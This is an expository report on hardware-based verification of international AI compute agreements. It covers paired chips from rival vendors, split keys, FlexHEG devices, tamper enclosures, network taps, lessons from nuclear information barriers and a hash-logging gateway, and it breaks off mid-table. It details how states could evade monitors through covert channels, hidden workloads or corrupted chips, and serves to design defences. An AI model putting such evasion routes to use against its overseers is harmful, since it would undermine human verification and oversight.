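The governments should also agree in advance on what they will do if they can no longer trust the chips' reports. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to need relatively little preparation, although it is unclear how well they would work. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. Both sides could do the same if a flaw were found but nobody had cheated, until they had replaced the faulty chips. Without this fallback, a state that reported an unpatchable flaw would discredit the evidence the agreement relied on, so even an honest government might prefer not to report it.

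## Attestation from chips made by several vendors

Two rival governments could put two security chips in every AI machine, one from each bloc, and accept a report only if both chips agreed. Each government could then believe the report without trusting the other's chip. A false report would get through only if the two blocs colluded or someone corrupted both chips.

Machines already contain chips from several vendors, but that alone doesn't provide this protection. An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode and the Intel or AMD processor beside it attest to different parts of the machine, which is why TEE.fail needed keys only from the processor. Two chips can corroborate each other only if both attest to the same fact and each establishes it independently. If both merely sign a hash that the GPU supplies, they will sign it even when it is false.

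### Paired processors and swapped enclosures

Aarne and Petrie suggest sending everything through two guarantee processors that follow the same specification, one designed and made by each of two blocs. The device would compare their outputs and might lock down if they differed. This works best when there are only two blocs and the members of each trust one another. A country outside both could also rely on the device, as long as it believed the blocs would not collude.

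Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be bearable. If the cost of the security parts rose from 5 to 10 per cent of the price of the AI chips, a government with $3 billion worth of H100s would pay another $150 million.

A comparator has to check the two processors' outputs against each other, and anyone who can tamper with it can defeat both processors. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. An intruder who knew a secret way through the American enclosure would still have to get through the Chinese one. But if each enclosure disables the device when it detects tampering, either maker could also build in a hidden way to trigger this response.

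One proposal, in which each bloc builds the enclosures for the other's AI chips, needs no duplicate parts. The United States would want the enclosures it supplied to China to be strong, because they would protect evidence that the United States relied on. China would have the same motive to make strong enclosures for American chips.

Aarne and Petrie don't extend this exchange to the guarantee processor, because its maker might abuse the licensing mechanism. Keeping the maker away from the finished machines limits the danger from a flawed enclosure, but it would help little here, because the trigger could arrive in a licence that the owner had to install. A processor that only reported would have no licences to abuse, but it would still handle the owner's data and send signed messages to a rival.

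### What a second chip does to each fear

Suppose a device has m chips, and each is corrupt with probability q, independently of the others. All of them are corrupt with probability q^m, and at least one is corrupt with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. The table uses q = 0.1.

| Chips | All corrupt, so a false clean report can pass | At least one corrupt, so a leak or shutdown is possible |
|---|---|---|
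| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A second chip therefore makes a false clean report ten times less likely but nearly doubles the risk of a leak or shutdown. It also nearly doubles the risk of a false alarm, because a false report from either chip is enough to cause a disagreement. The disagreement would not show which chip was wrong, and each government would probably blame the other's chip.

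The figure for leaks is too pessimistic for a device that releases only outputs on which both chips agree, because a corrupt chip can't leak a secret through those outputs by itself. It would need a channel that isn't compared between the chips, such as radio emissions, small changes in power consumption, or the chips' signatures, which differ even on the same report because the chips have different keys.

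Adding a third chip and taking a majority vote would cut the risk of a shutdown from 19 per cent, with two chips that must agree, to 2.8 per cent. It would also raise the risk of a false clean report from 1 to 2.8 per cent. If each chip independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the probability that at least two of the three are corrupt is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. The third chip would have to come from a country that neither bloc could influence, and it would be one more chip that might leak.

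### Why rival chips are not random draws

These formulas model corruption as random and equally likely to affect any chip. In an agreement between rivals, however, the danger from a chip depends on who made it and whose data centre it is in.

An American data centre might contain one American chip and one Chinese chip. If the United States is cheating, it has probably corrupted the American chip, so China learns almost nothing from that chip's report. The Chinese chip's maker has no reason to hide American cheating, but the chip is in an American building, where engineers can attack it. Suppose the American chip has a 90 per cent chance of giving a false report and the Americans have a 20 per cent chance of breaking the Chinese one. If these chances are independent, China would miss the cheating 18 per cent of the time. With its own chip alone, China would do almost as well, missing it 20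 per cent of the time.

The American chip is useful mainly to the United States, because it can stop the Chinese chip from sending out anything else. But an American data centre that uses only American chips faces little risk from their maker. Pairing adds a Chinese chip that has access to the data and whose maker has a motive to leak secrets or stop the machine. Pairing therefore reduces the Verifier's fear of false reports but gives the Prover more reason to fear leaks and shutdown.

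Collusion is a greater worry for other countries than for the United States and China. Those two are unlikely to help each other cheat on a limit that protects them from each other, but they might agree to hide something from everyone else.

### Splitting a key among untrusted chips

In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) present a system in which no chip ever holds the whole key, and adding chips does not increase what each one could leak. They note that earlier designs repeated the same computation on every chip, which does nothing to keep data confidential.

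Researchers built a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips in groups of three, with each chip in a group from a different manufacturer. The chips in a group create a key together and hold one share each, as in a threshold signature, and all three must take part to sign or decrypt. A separate controller carries messages between them. Even if the controller is also malicious, it can block messages but not forge them, because the chips sign their messages and encrypt them where necessary.

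The extra chips add little time because they work in parallel. Decryption took 119 milliseconds, and groups of up to ten chips were less than 0.8 per cent slower than a single chip. Signing took about 517 milliseconds for a group of any size, apart from a preparatory step that the board can complete in advance. Only key generation slowed noticeably, by 303 milliseconds for a group of three. With all 40 groups working, the board produced 77 signatures a second. At that rate, it could sign a report for each of 100,000 AI chips in about 22 minutes.

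A group of three chips keeps its key secret even if two are malicious. But if one chip stops working, the group can't sign. Spare groups don't help if a manufacturer deliberately disables its chips, because every group contains chips from the same three manufacturers. Mavroudis and colleagues accept this because a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that secretly leaks information. That makes sense for a company with a choice of suppliers, but China could not simply replace a disabled American chip if the agreement required an American chip in that place.

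Mavroudis and colleagues give the chance that a group of chips from k factories is secure as 1 − q^k, where q is the chance that any one factory fails. This assumes that the factories fail independently. If all the chips come from one design house, the system protects only against tampering in the factory.

The board protects keys but doesn't check the statements it signs, so an authorised computer can have it sign a false attestation. The system also relies on trusted people to write the chips' software and choose the chips, and two governments would have to share those jobs. Splitting secrets is practical for a short key, but known methods of computing on split data are far too slow for training a large AI model. A guarantee processor that inspected the model's data would therefore still see all of it.

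### A Chinese monitor beside Intel's cores

Jintide, a server processor for the Chinese market, already combines chips designed in rival countries in one package. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip designer repacks Intel 5th Gen Xeon Emerald Rapids CPUs* traces it to a 2016 partnership between Intel, Tsinghua University in Beijing and Montage Technology, a Shanghai chip company. *Jintide* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes the first generation, which put two Chinese-designed monitoring chips next to Intel's cores and further tracing chips on the memory modules.

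The monitoring chips check short samples of the processor's work.

1. They record the processor's state at the start of an interval of about 100 microseconds.
2. They log what the processor reads from and writes to memory, and its traffic with other devices.
3. They record its state at the end.
4. They replay the same instructions on a model of how the processor should behave and compare the results. They ignore harmless differences, such as an extra read from memory, but report an incorrect change to the data.

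Liu and colleagues found that checking once a second slowed the processor by about 8 per cent and gave a 0.02 per cent chance of detection on one machine. Checking every ten seconds reduced the slowdown to 1 per cent and the chance of detection to 0.002 per cent. They calculated that with checks every ten seconds on 300,000 machines, the chance of detection on at least one would be 99.8 per cent. As with opening a sample of chips, this method works well against a flaw that appears on every machine but poorly against a backdoor that someone uses once on one machine. Liu and colleagues concede that no rule can detect every attack.

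Tom's Hardware's *China gets Intel Xeon 6P Granite Rapids CPUs repackaged with added security* describes the sixth generation of a product that puts a Chinese monitor next to Intel's silicon. The package includes a root of trust that can hold the Intel processor in reset at start-up. The product is evidence that an American chipmaker will accept such an arrangement, and continue it over several generations.

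But Jintide, like Hygon's processors, reassures only the Chinese owner, because the monitor is Chinese too. An American monitor could give the United States evidence, but if it worked like Jintide, it would record the contents of the Prover's memory.

### Flaws that both chips share

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separate teams make independent mistakes. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

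Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases. Each program was right more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. Two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four of them, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is not always true when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

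Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems, including models from American and Chinese companies, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The 48 programs that passed the initial tests failed together in 429 cases, against 115 expected. Many calculated the wrong circle around three points, a mistake that appeared in all three programming languages. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But the worst trios failed 419 times, because at least two of their programs were wrong in the same cases.

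Both experiments used small programs and honest mistakes, so they don't show how often two security chips would share a flaw. They do suggest that q² underestimates the chance that both fail. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the common specification contains a flaw that defeats every chip built to it. The chance that both chips fail then rises from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. With a third chip, the chance that all three fail is still 2.1 per cent, and adding more chips can't bring the chance of total failure below 2 per cent. A state trying to cheat would concentrate on flaws of this kind, since one discovery would defeat the whole device.

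Commercial security chips from different vendors have had the same flaws. Quarkslab's *Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code* describes two memory errors in the reference code for the Trusted Platform Module standard, which affected several software versions of the module and a number of hardware ones. The TEE.fail attack worked against both Intel and AMD because, as SC Media explains, both had chosen deterministic memory encryption, which turns the same data in the same place into the same encrypted text every time. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeats.

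Chips from rival countries can also come from the same factory. TSMC, which makes the H100, also made Jintide's monitoring chips. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and found silicon from TSMC inside.

Design software is another source that chip vendors share. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, supply most of the world's advanced chip-design tools. A doctored tool, like Thompson's compiler, could put the same backdoor into an American and a Chinese chip.

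Governments could remove some of these links. A guarantee processor doesn't need the newest manufacturing process, so each country could make its own at home. Jintide's monitoring chips used a 28 nm process, which Chinese factories also have. Each country could also use different design tools and have its own engineers write the circuit from scratch. The specification is much harder to separate because the two chips have to produce matching outputs, so it deserves the closest joint review.

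### Who makes the comparator

If the chips only send reports, the device may not need a comparator. The American and Chinese chips could each sign their own report, and each government could check the signature it trusted. Like the controller on Mavroudis and colleagues' board, the equipment carrying the reports could lose them but not forge them.

A device that enforces rules has to compare outputs before it lets data through. An American-made comparator might let mismatched outputs through in American data centres or report false mismatches in Chinese ones. Placing the two processors in series would not solve this, because the second could change what the first had approved.

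A comparator only checks whether two streams of data are identical, so the two sides could design and inspect it together much more easily than a whole guarantee processor. It would have to keep up with all the traffic it checked, and it would need enclosures that both sides trusted.

The two governments would still have to decide what happens when the outputs differ. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that compared separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, a large enough difference disconnected the computers controlling the flaps, and the crew could continue safely with backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a difference turned the signals red. Stopping a train is safe, but locking a data centre would harm a government that fears a shutdown.

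Uncompromised chips may also give different results. Knight and Leveson had to give all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers, because calculating in a different order could slightly change the result. The specification for paired processors would have to define details such as rounding and timing. Even then, if each device had one accidental mismatch every ten years, 100,000 devices would produce about 27 a day. These could be investigated if the system only reported them, but locking a device after every mismatch would be very disruptive.

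### Whether Chinese AI chips can attest

The two blocs could also compare reports from their AI chips directly, but each bloc's chips would need attestation that the other could check. Hygon's server processors offer attestation, but they derive from AMD designs, which makes them a poor choice to pair with an AMD chip. In 2024, researchers at Huawei described Ascend-CC, a design that adds encryption and attestation to the company's Ascend AI processors.

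A research design doesn't show what buyers of Ascend chips receive. An American Verifier would also need published certificates, reference values and a way to check for revoked keys, all of which NVIDIA provides for the H100. With separate guarantee processors, the two blocs could build the reporting system outside the AI chips and wouldn't have to depend on the chips' own attestation.

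## Jointly built devices outside the AI chip

Two governments could put their shared root of trust in a separate device beside the AI chip, without having to trust the chip itself. The monitoring device would not need to train models, so it can be small, slow and completely open, and the two rivals could design and inspect it together.

The drawback is that such a device has to infer the AI chip's activity from the data that passes in and out or the electricity the chip consumes.

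### How a FlexHEG device works

In a FlexHEG device, a sealed enclosure holds one or more AI chips and the guarantee processor that checks their work. In their 2025 technical report, Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers could normally bear an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent, rising to 5 per cent if regulations required the devices and 20 per cent with high-level support. Paired processors might add 10 per cent, so by these estimates they would need strong political backing.

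For the most robust guarantees, they propose an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the AI chip. An interlock closer to the chip gives the guarantee processor more information but has to handle more data.

| Link that the interlock controls | Data per second | Computing needed to encrypt it, as a share of an H100's |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
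| Direct links between GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| Link towards the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne think the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, is a promising place for a jointly built device. These cards can already run programs and encrypt data. Operators can also swap them, as Amazon does in its racks of NVIDIA chips.

Because the guarantee processors control the encryption, they can establish which chips are working together.

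1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices on its list, either in a stored table or by asking an outside authority for permission.
3. It chooses a random session key, encrypts it with those public keys and sends it to the listed devices.
4. The interlock uses the session key to encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, so a device that isn't on the list can't read the data.

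An outside authority could stop any large job by refusing permission, so a state that feared a shutdown would prefer the stored table. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors production publish its own table of keys for others to compare. The scheme's weakness is that each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, so someone who broke into a single device could read what its partners had sent and forge messages from them.

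The guarantee processor could draw on several kinds of evidence.

| Source | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model's structure and its state at a given moment | An attacker may be able to falsify the readings on the way |
| Instructions | The kind of work | Useful only if the AI chip carries them out as stated |
| Network traffic | How the chips share a job | Leaves out work inside one enclosure |
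| Built-in counters | The number of operations | The untrusted AI chip supplies the figures |
| Power use | Roughly how much work the chip does | Other heavy computing can look similar |

With access to memory, the guarantee processor could take snapshots at random moments and store their hashes. The developer would later give auditors the matching snapshots, along with the code and data that took the model from one to the next. Petrie and Aarne would also like the processor to be able to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processing units. That would take more than ten trillion operations a second, and a processor that fast would no longer be a small, simple part that two governments could inspect completely.

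The prototype they mention is much more modest. It takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the AI chip. Ansari also warns that relying on one guarantee processor would create a single point of failure.

### Retrofitted and integrated versions

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give the best security. Signals inside a chip are hard to intercept, and if the factory prints both parts from the same mask, nobody can divert the chips before the guarantee processor goes in. But the AI chip's maker would have to cooperate, and the shared anchor would again be surrounded by that company's secret circuits. It would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

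A retrofitted device could reach existing chips sooner. It could replace the network card or the module that manages the server, or plug into a spare slot and read the AI chip's memory. NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly, but its confidential mode, which is meant to protect customers, currently blocks this and would also block inspectors. A retrofitted device is also easier to detach, and one that sits off the main data path is easier to fool.

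Retrofitting would also let both rivals use the same device. The United States could fit it to NVIDIA chips and China could fit it to Huawei chips, which matters if export controls keep China from buying the newest American hardware.

### The enclosure

An enclosure can have a fine conductive mesh in its walls. A drill that cut the mesh would change its electrical resistance and set off the tamper response. A battery would power the sensors if someone unplugged the machine. In the overview by Petrie and colleagues, the tamper response erases the device's secrets, including the key it uses to sign reports.

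Another design calculates the key from measurements of the mesh each time the device needs it. Damaging the mesh changes the measurements and so destroys the key. This works without a battery, but the calculation may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

Erasing the key would be enough for a reporting agreement. An agreement with enforced rules would also require the device to disable the AI chip, because otherwise a Prover could remove the enclosure and use the chip freely. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that send a destructive surge through the chip or, more experimentally, a reactive material that burns its circuits. Any such mechanism gives the owner more reason to fear a shutdown. Petrie and colleagues would keep it completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

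Heat makes the enclosure harder to build. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving a gap for a probe. Air could flow through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, or liquid could circulate inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but a single break-in would expose every chip inside, and someone might have to open the enclosure if a chip broke.

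Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't estimate the cost per device. When they wrote, four products held the highest rating under the main American standard, and the public knew little about how these products' defences worked. Secrecy is common in this field because attackers have the advantage. Two rival governments could not rely on secrecy, because the state most likely to attack the enclosure would have helped design it.

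The proponents' best answer is that a reporting agreement needs only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras for this. A skilled team might open one device unnoticed, but doing the same to a large share of a data centre would be much harder.

### Network taps and analogue sensors

Baker and colleagues describe simpler devices that would not have to control the AI chip. A network tap copies some of the data passing between machines. An analogue sensor records a physical quantity, such as power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions.

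Tapping the links between chips would mean redesigning proprietary hardware that carries around a terabyte per second. Links between servers are slower and easier to reach, but even at 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The taps would therefore save random samples. On a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides secure, inspectors would rerun some of the recorded instructions to check that they did what the Prover claimed. They would then compare the traffic with the declared program, a step that Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. The Prover would also have to share its encryption keys with machines it supervises, or leave the traffic unencrypted.

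Power sensors could reveal hidden work if the declared job runs more slowly than it should, the chips use more electricity than the job needs, or the pattern of readings is wrong. Inspectors would need a good estimate of what the job should require. If their estimate were accurate to within 5 per cent, the Prover could hide the work of 5,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, but only two months to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

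Baker and colleagues accept errors of this kind and expect outside monitoring to work best early in an agreement, because developers need less computing each year to reach the same capability. There is little evidence on deliberate evasion. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power, network and processor data, but nobody had systematically tested it against users who disguised their work.

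Taps and sensors could also be tools for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple, open design and perhaps develop it together. The Prover would watch production, scan the devices for additions and take some apart. It could also keep the devices offline, so that they couldn't easily send secrets out and the Verifier couldn't send a sabotage command to all of them at once. The Verifier would want suppliers it trusted, and enclosures that its inspectors could open at random to look for tampering.

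Limiting the monitors' output slows any leak of secrets. If the monitors in a data centre together released one pass-or-fail result a day, a malicious design would need 256 days to leak a 256-bit encryption key, and every false "fail" would prompt an investigation. If 10,000 devices each released their own daily result, they could leak the key in a day. FlexHEG devices could pool their measurements into a single claim, such as that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations.

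### Nuclear information barriers

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. Inspectors can confirm that a container holds a real nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. An information barrier is an instrument that makes the measurement but shows only whether the object passed. The host, like a Prover, has to be sure that the instrument leaks nothing else, and the inspectors, like a Verifier, have to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it.

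In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to put material from dismantled weapons under the agency's inspection. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an instrument that American researchers developed to support the initiative. Four computers collected data from the detectors, and a fifth combined the results to check six properties of the object being measured.

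Visitors were hard to convince because the Americans had built the equipment and controlled the building. Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019) recounts that Russian inspectors visiting the United States in the early 2000s saw only a green light. One of them said it proved that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, and the three parties never put its inspections into practice.

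Britain and Norway tried building an instrument together from the start. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes how they began in 2007 and produced a light, battery-powered device from standard commercial electronics. The device checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold. In 2012 they tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European inspectors present, and then improved its accuracy. By 2015 it worked in the laboratory, but the two countries were still considering how to interpret its results for an unknown object at a working weapons site.

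In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons establishment, Norwegian inspectors learned so little about the building that they couldn't rule out ways for the host to make the instrument give false readings, and they failed to develop a suitable inspection plan. An inspector in a data centre would have the same difficulty if nobody could say which machines a power cable served. Britain and Norway are close allies, so their experience probably understates the difficulty for the United States and China.

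Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no information barrier had ever satisfied both host and inspector. This is discouraging for AI monitors, which would have a harder job. A warhead inspection uses an instrument to answer one question about a stationary object, whereas an AI monitor would have to deal with a data centre that runs many programs for years, under rules that may change.

Some researchers have responded by removing digital electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports an analogue circuit, with no software, that distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake. It argues that inspectors cannot currently inspect modern digital chips completely. A circuit without software is easier to check, but the parties must agree in advance on exactly what it will measure. FlexHEG's designers want rules they can update, so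 they must accept some of the complexity that the analogue design tries to avoid.

### One unit to use and another to take apart

The host and the inspectors each want to be the last to examine an instrument in private. The host won't let inspectors take it away after use, because it may contain secrets, and the inspectors don't want to rely on equipment the host has had to itself. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, propose a way around this in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*.

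1. The two sides design the instrument together.
2. The host privately checks several identical copies.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
4. They take the second copy apart in their own laboratory and compare it with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the first copy together and then use it. It stays with the host.

A host that has secretly altered some of the copies succeeds only if the inspectors use an altered copy and take home only sound ones. The table shows the odds with ten copies, assuming that the inspectors always recognise an altered copy they take home.

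| Altered copies | Cheating succeeds if inspectors take one home | Cheating succeeds if they take three home | Chance of exposure if they take three home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 28% | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Taking three copies home cuts the host's best chance from 28 to 13 per cent. The method would suit AI monitors well, because a Prover could hardly let a device that had handled its model's weights leave the country, but it could give up an unused copy.

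The UK government (2012) described a similar bargain in its exercise with Norway, where the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. MacArthur and colleagues caution that the practicalities are poorly understood. Each side has to guard the copies at certain stages, which can be expensive, and the host may allow little testing on site. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, which a Verifier looking for deliberate cheating can't assume.

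### Processors from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. They argue that nobody designing a chip at the time would have planted a flaw to defeat an instrument that did not yet exist. The chip is also so limited that hiding malicious software on it would be very hard. Enthusiasts have photographed its circuits and built a working replica out of individual transistors.

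The instrument counts gamma rays from an object and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. For each range, it compares the measured count, M, with the count from a trusted reference object, T, by calculating (M − T)² ÷ T. It adds up the 12 results, and the object fails if the total exceeds an agreed limit. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, and a measurement lasts two or three minutes. The instrument clearly separated a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, in 150 measurements of each. These were weak laboratory sources standing in for warheads.

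The 6502 is an old design, but a company still makes it, so inspectors would have to confirm a particular chip's age or compare its circuits with the known design, perhaps under an X-ray microscope. The prototype also has a separate chip that turns the detector's signals into numbers. If someone tampered with that chip, it could send the processor false readings even if the processor itself was sound.

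Such a processor would be too slow for some tasks in a data centre. The instrument can record at most about 20,000 one-byte readings per second, while a tap between servers might carry five million times as much data. A 1970s chip could therefore probably run a simple power meter but not an interlock. The meter would not need a signing key if inspectors read it in person.

### Whether separate devices escape the vendor problem

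Moving the root of trust off the AI chip changes which vendors matter, but the governments still depend on whoever makes the device's parts. The British-Norwegian instrument used a commercial microcontroller, and a modern guarantee processor would need to be made in a factory that both governments supervised.

Petrie and Aarne suggest using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user arranges after manufacture. Their regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot. The governments could also choose among many equivalent arrangements, so a factory would not know where to put a hardware Trojan. Kütt and Glaser are warier, and say that FPGAs and proprietary components helped make earlier information barriers complex. The two largest FPGA makers, AMD and Altera, are American, so China would still have to worry about the vendor. An FPGA seems a reasonable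 defence against a factory that has to plant a Trojan in advance, but the rest of the chip would still need to be inspected.

The device could also fail to detect some of the AI chip's work. For example, a monitor on the network card would miss traffic that stayed inside a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. This gap matters little for the largest training runs, since one rack would need more than 40 years to perform 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. It matters more if the agreement restricts the use of finished models, because a finished model could easily fit in one rack.

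A Prover might also disguise a forbidden model as ordinary data. Baker and colleagues suggest that a monitor could fill most of a cluster's memory with random data and then ask for it back, which would leave little room for a hidden model during the test. They would also rerun samples of the declared work, because a disguise that passed one check might fail another.

The AI chip's maker could still mislead inspectors about the chip itself. If a chip could do twice as much work per watt as its maker claimed, inspectors with an accurate power meter would still miss half of what it could do. Baker and colleagues propose comparing new chips with known ones, or scanning sample chips to calculate how much work they can do in each clock cycle. A comparison would probably expose a large lie, since engineers know roughly what each manufacturing generation can achieve. Ruling out a small lie would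 require taking apart the AI chip, which the separate device was meant to avoid.

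## Monitoring in which each side trusts only its own components

A jointly built monitor still contains a processor that both governments must trust. The governments could instead each supply some of the parts and connect them so that each side's equipment checks what the other side's equipment does. Cankaya and colleagues published a design of this kind in June 2026. Their Secure Gateway Device sits between a data centre and the outside world and keeps a fingerprint of everything that passes through. The Verifier can later pick any fingerprint and ask the Prover to account for the data behind it.

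### Hashes and coin flips

The fingerprints are hashes, like the measurements in an attestation report. Under SHA-256, a standard method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second message with the same hash, so if the Verifier holds the hash of a message, the Prover can't later pass off a different message as the original.

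Hashes also let two rivals choose a random number together. Suppose they need four binary digits.

1. The Prover picks 0110 and the Verifier picks 1011. Each adds a long random string to its digits and sends the other a hash of the result. Without the string, the other side could hash all 16 possible choices and see which one matched.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, each side reveals its digits and its string, and the other checks them against the hash.
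3. They compare the digits one by one, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is 1101.

The result is random if at least one side chose at random, as with the numbers that rivals might combine in a key ceremony. The side that reveals second could learn the result before revealing its choice and refuse to continue, but the other side would notice.

### How the gateway works

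The gateway should preferably sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic, so that it receives readable data. The AI chips behind it must have no other connection to the outside, so any reply to a customer would pass through the gateway.

1. **Cleaning the headers.** Data travels in packets, and each packet has a header with addresses and technical details. Some of the numbers in it are arbitrary. When a computer opens a connection, for example, it typically picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, and a Prover could hide nearly 15 bits of information in that choice. A component called an active warden overwrites such numbers with results from the coin flips. It remembers the originals so that answers still reach the right machine. Fixed numbers would be simpler, but hackers could predict them and hijack connections.

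2. **Retiming.** The gaps between packets could also carry a code, so the warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

3. **Hashing.** A processor that the Verifier trusts hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hash to the Verifier, over an optical fibre.

4. **Copying the hashes to the Prover.** A passive splitter on that fibre sends part of the light to the Prover. In its simplest form, it is two strands of glass fused together. The Prover hashes its own record of the traffic and checks that the Verifier received the same hashes and nothing else.

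5. **Cleaning the hashes.** The Prover's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on again, which removes any signal hidden in their timing or in the light. Another splitter lets the Verifier's processor check that the Prover didn't alter them.

Both sides also watch the warden's output through splitters to check that it used the agreed random numbers.

The hash processor is the part a Prover would fear most, since it comes from a rival and reads customers' data. But the Prover can calculate exactly what the processor should send, which is an advantage over an attestation report, whose signature could hide stolen data. Cankaya's later paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes signed hashes, which would lose this advantage unless the signature method allowed only one valid signature for each message.

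Hashes can also reveal short messages. AI services often send a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the gateway hashed every token separately, the Verifier could hash the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, compare the hashes, and read every reply. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised hashing chip could recover a plausible sequence of nearly seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

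The gateway cannot switch off the AI chips. A fault in it could cut the data centre off from its customers, but the Prover could reconnect the cables if it was willing to break the agreement openly.

### How many records to check

The odds are much like those for sampled chips. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of finding at least one. The chance is the same whether the data centre has produced a million records or a trillion.

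However, the share of false records may be much smaller than the share of forbidden computing. A secret training run could occupy thousands of chips for months and then send out a single file. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends out about 40 gigabytes per second, so a one-terabyte model would take up only 25 seconds of traffic. Inspectors who made 3,200 challenges a year would have about a 0.25 per cent chance of picking any of it, and making 3,200 a day would raise the chance to 60 per cent. A secret model that served users every day would be much easier to catch, because it would keep producing false records.

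Cankaya argues that inspectors don't need to make cheating impossible, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement can't risk being caught even once. Cheating is unattractive to a state if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm it would suffer if exposed is greater than the expected gain. This standard is reasonable for small violations but less reassuring if one stolen file could give a state a decisive lead.

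### Storage and cost

The Prover has to keep its data for as long as the Verifier may ask about it. For the same cluster, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this data would amount to 1,260 petabytes a year and need about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, which is under 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The Verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes.

These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume the gateway hashes each token separately and the service wraps every token in about 200 bytes of formatting. Hashing 100 packets at a time would cut the Verifier's share to 2 petabytes, although the Prover would then have to account for more data at each challenge.

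A demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the centre's total cost. Taps on the much faster internal links would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

### What could still get out

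Cankaya and colleagues accept that they cannot block every hidden message.

| Where a Prover could hide information | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's replies | 40 million bits a second | Reproduce each reply exactly |
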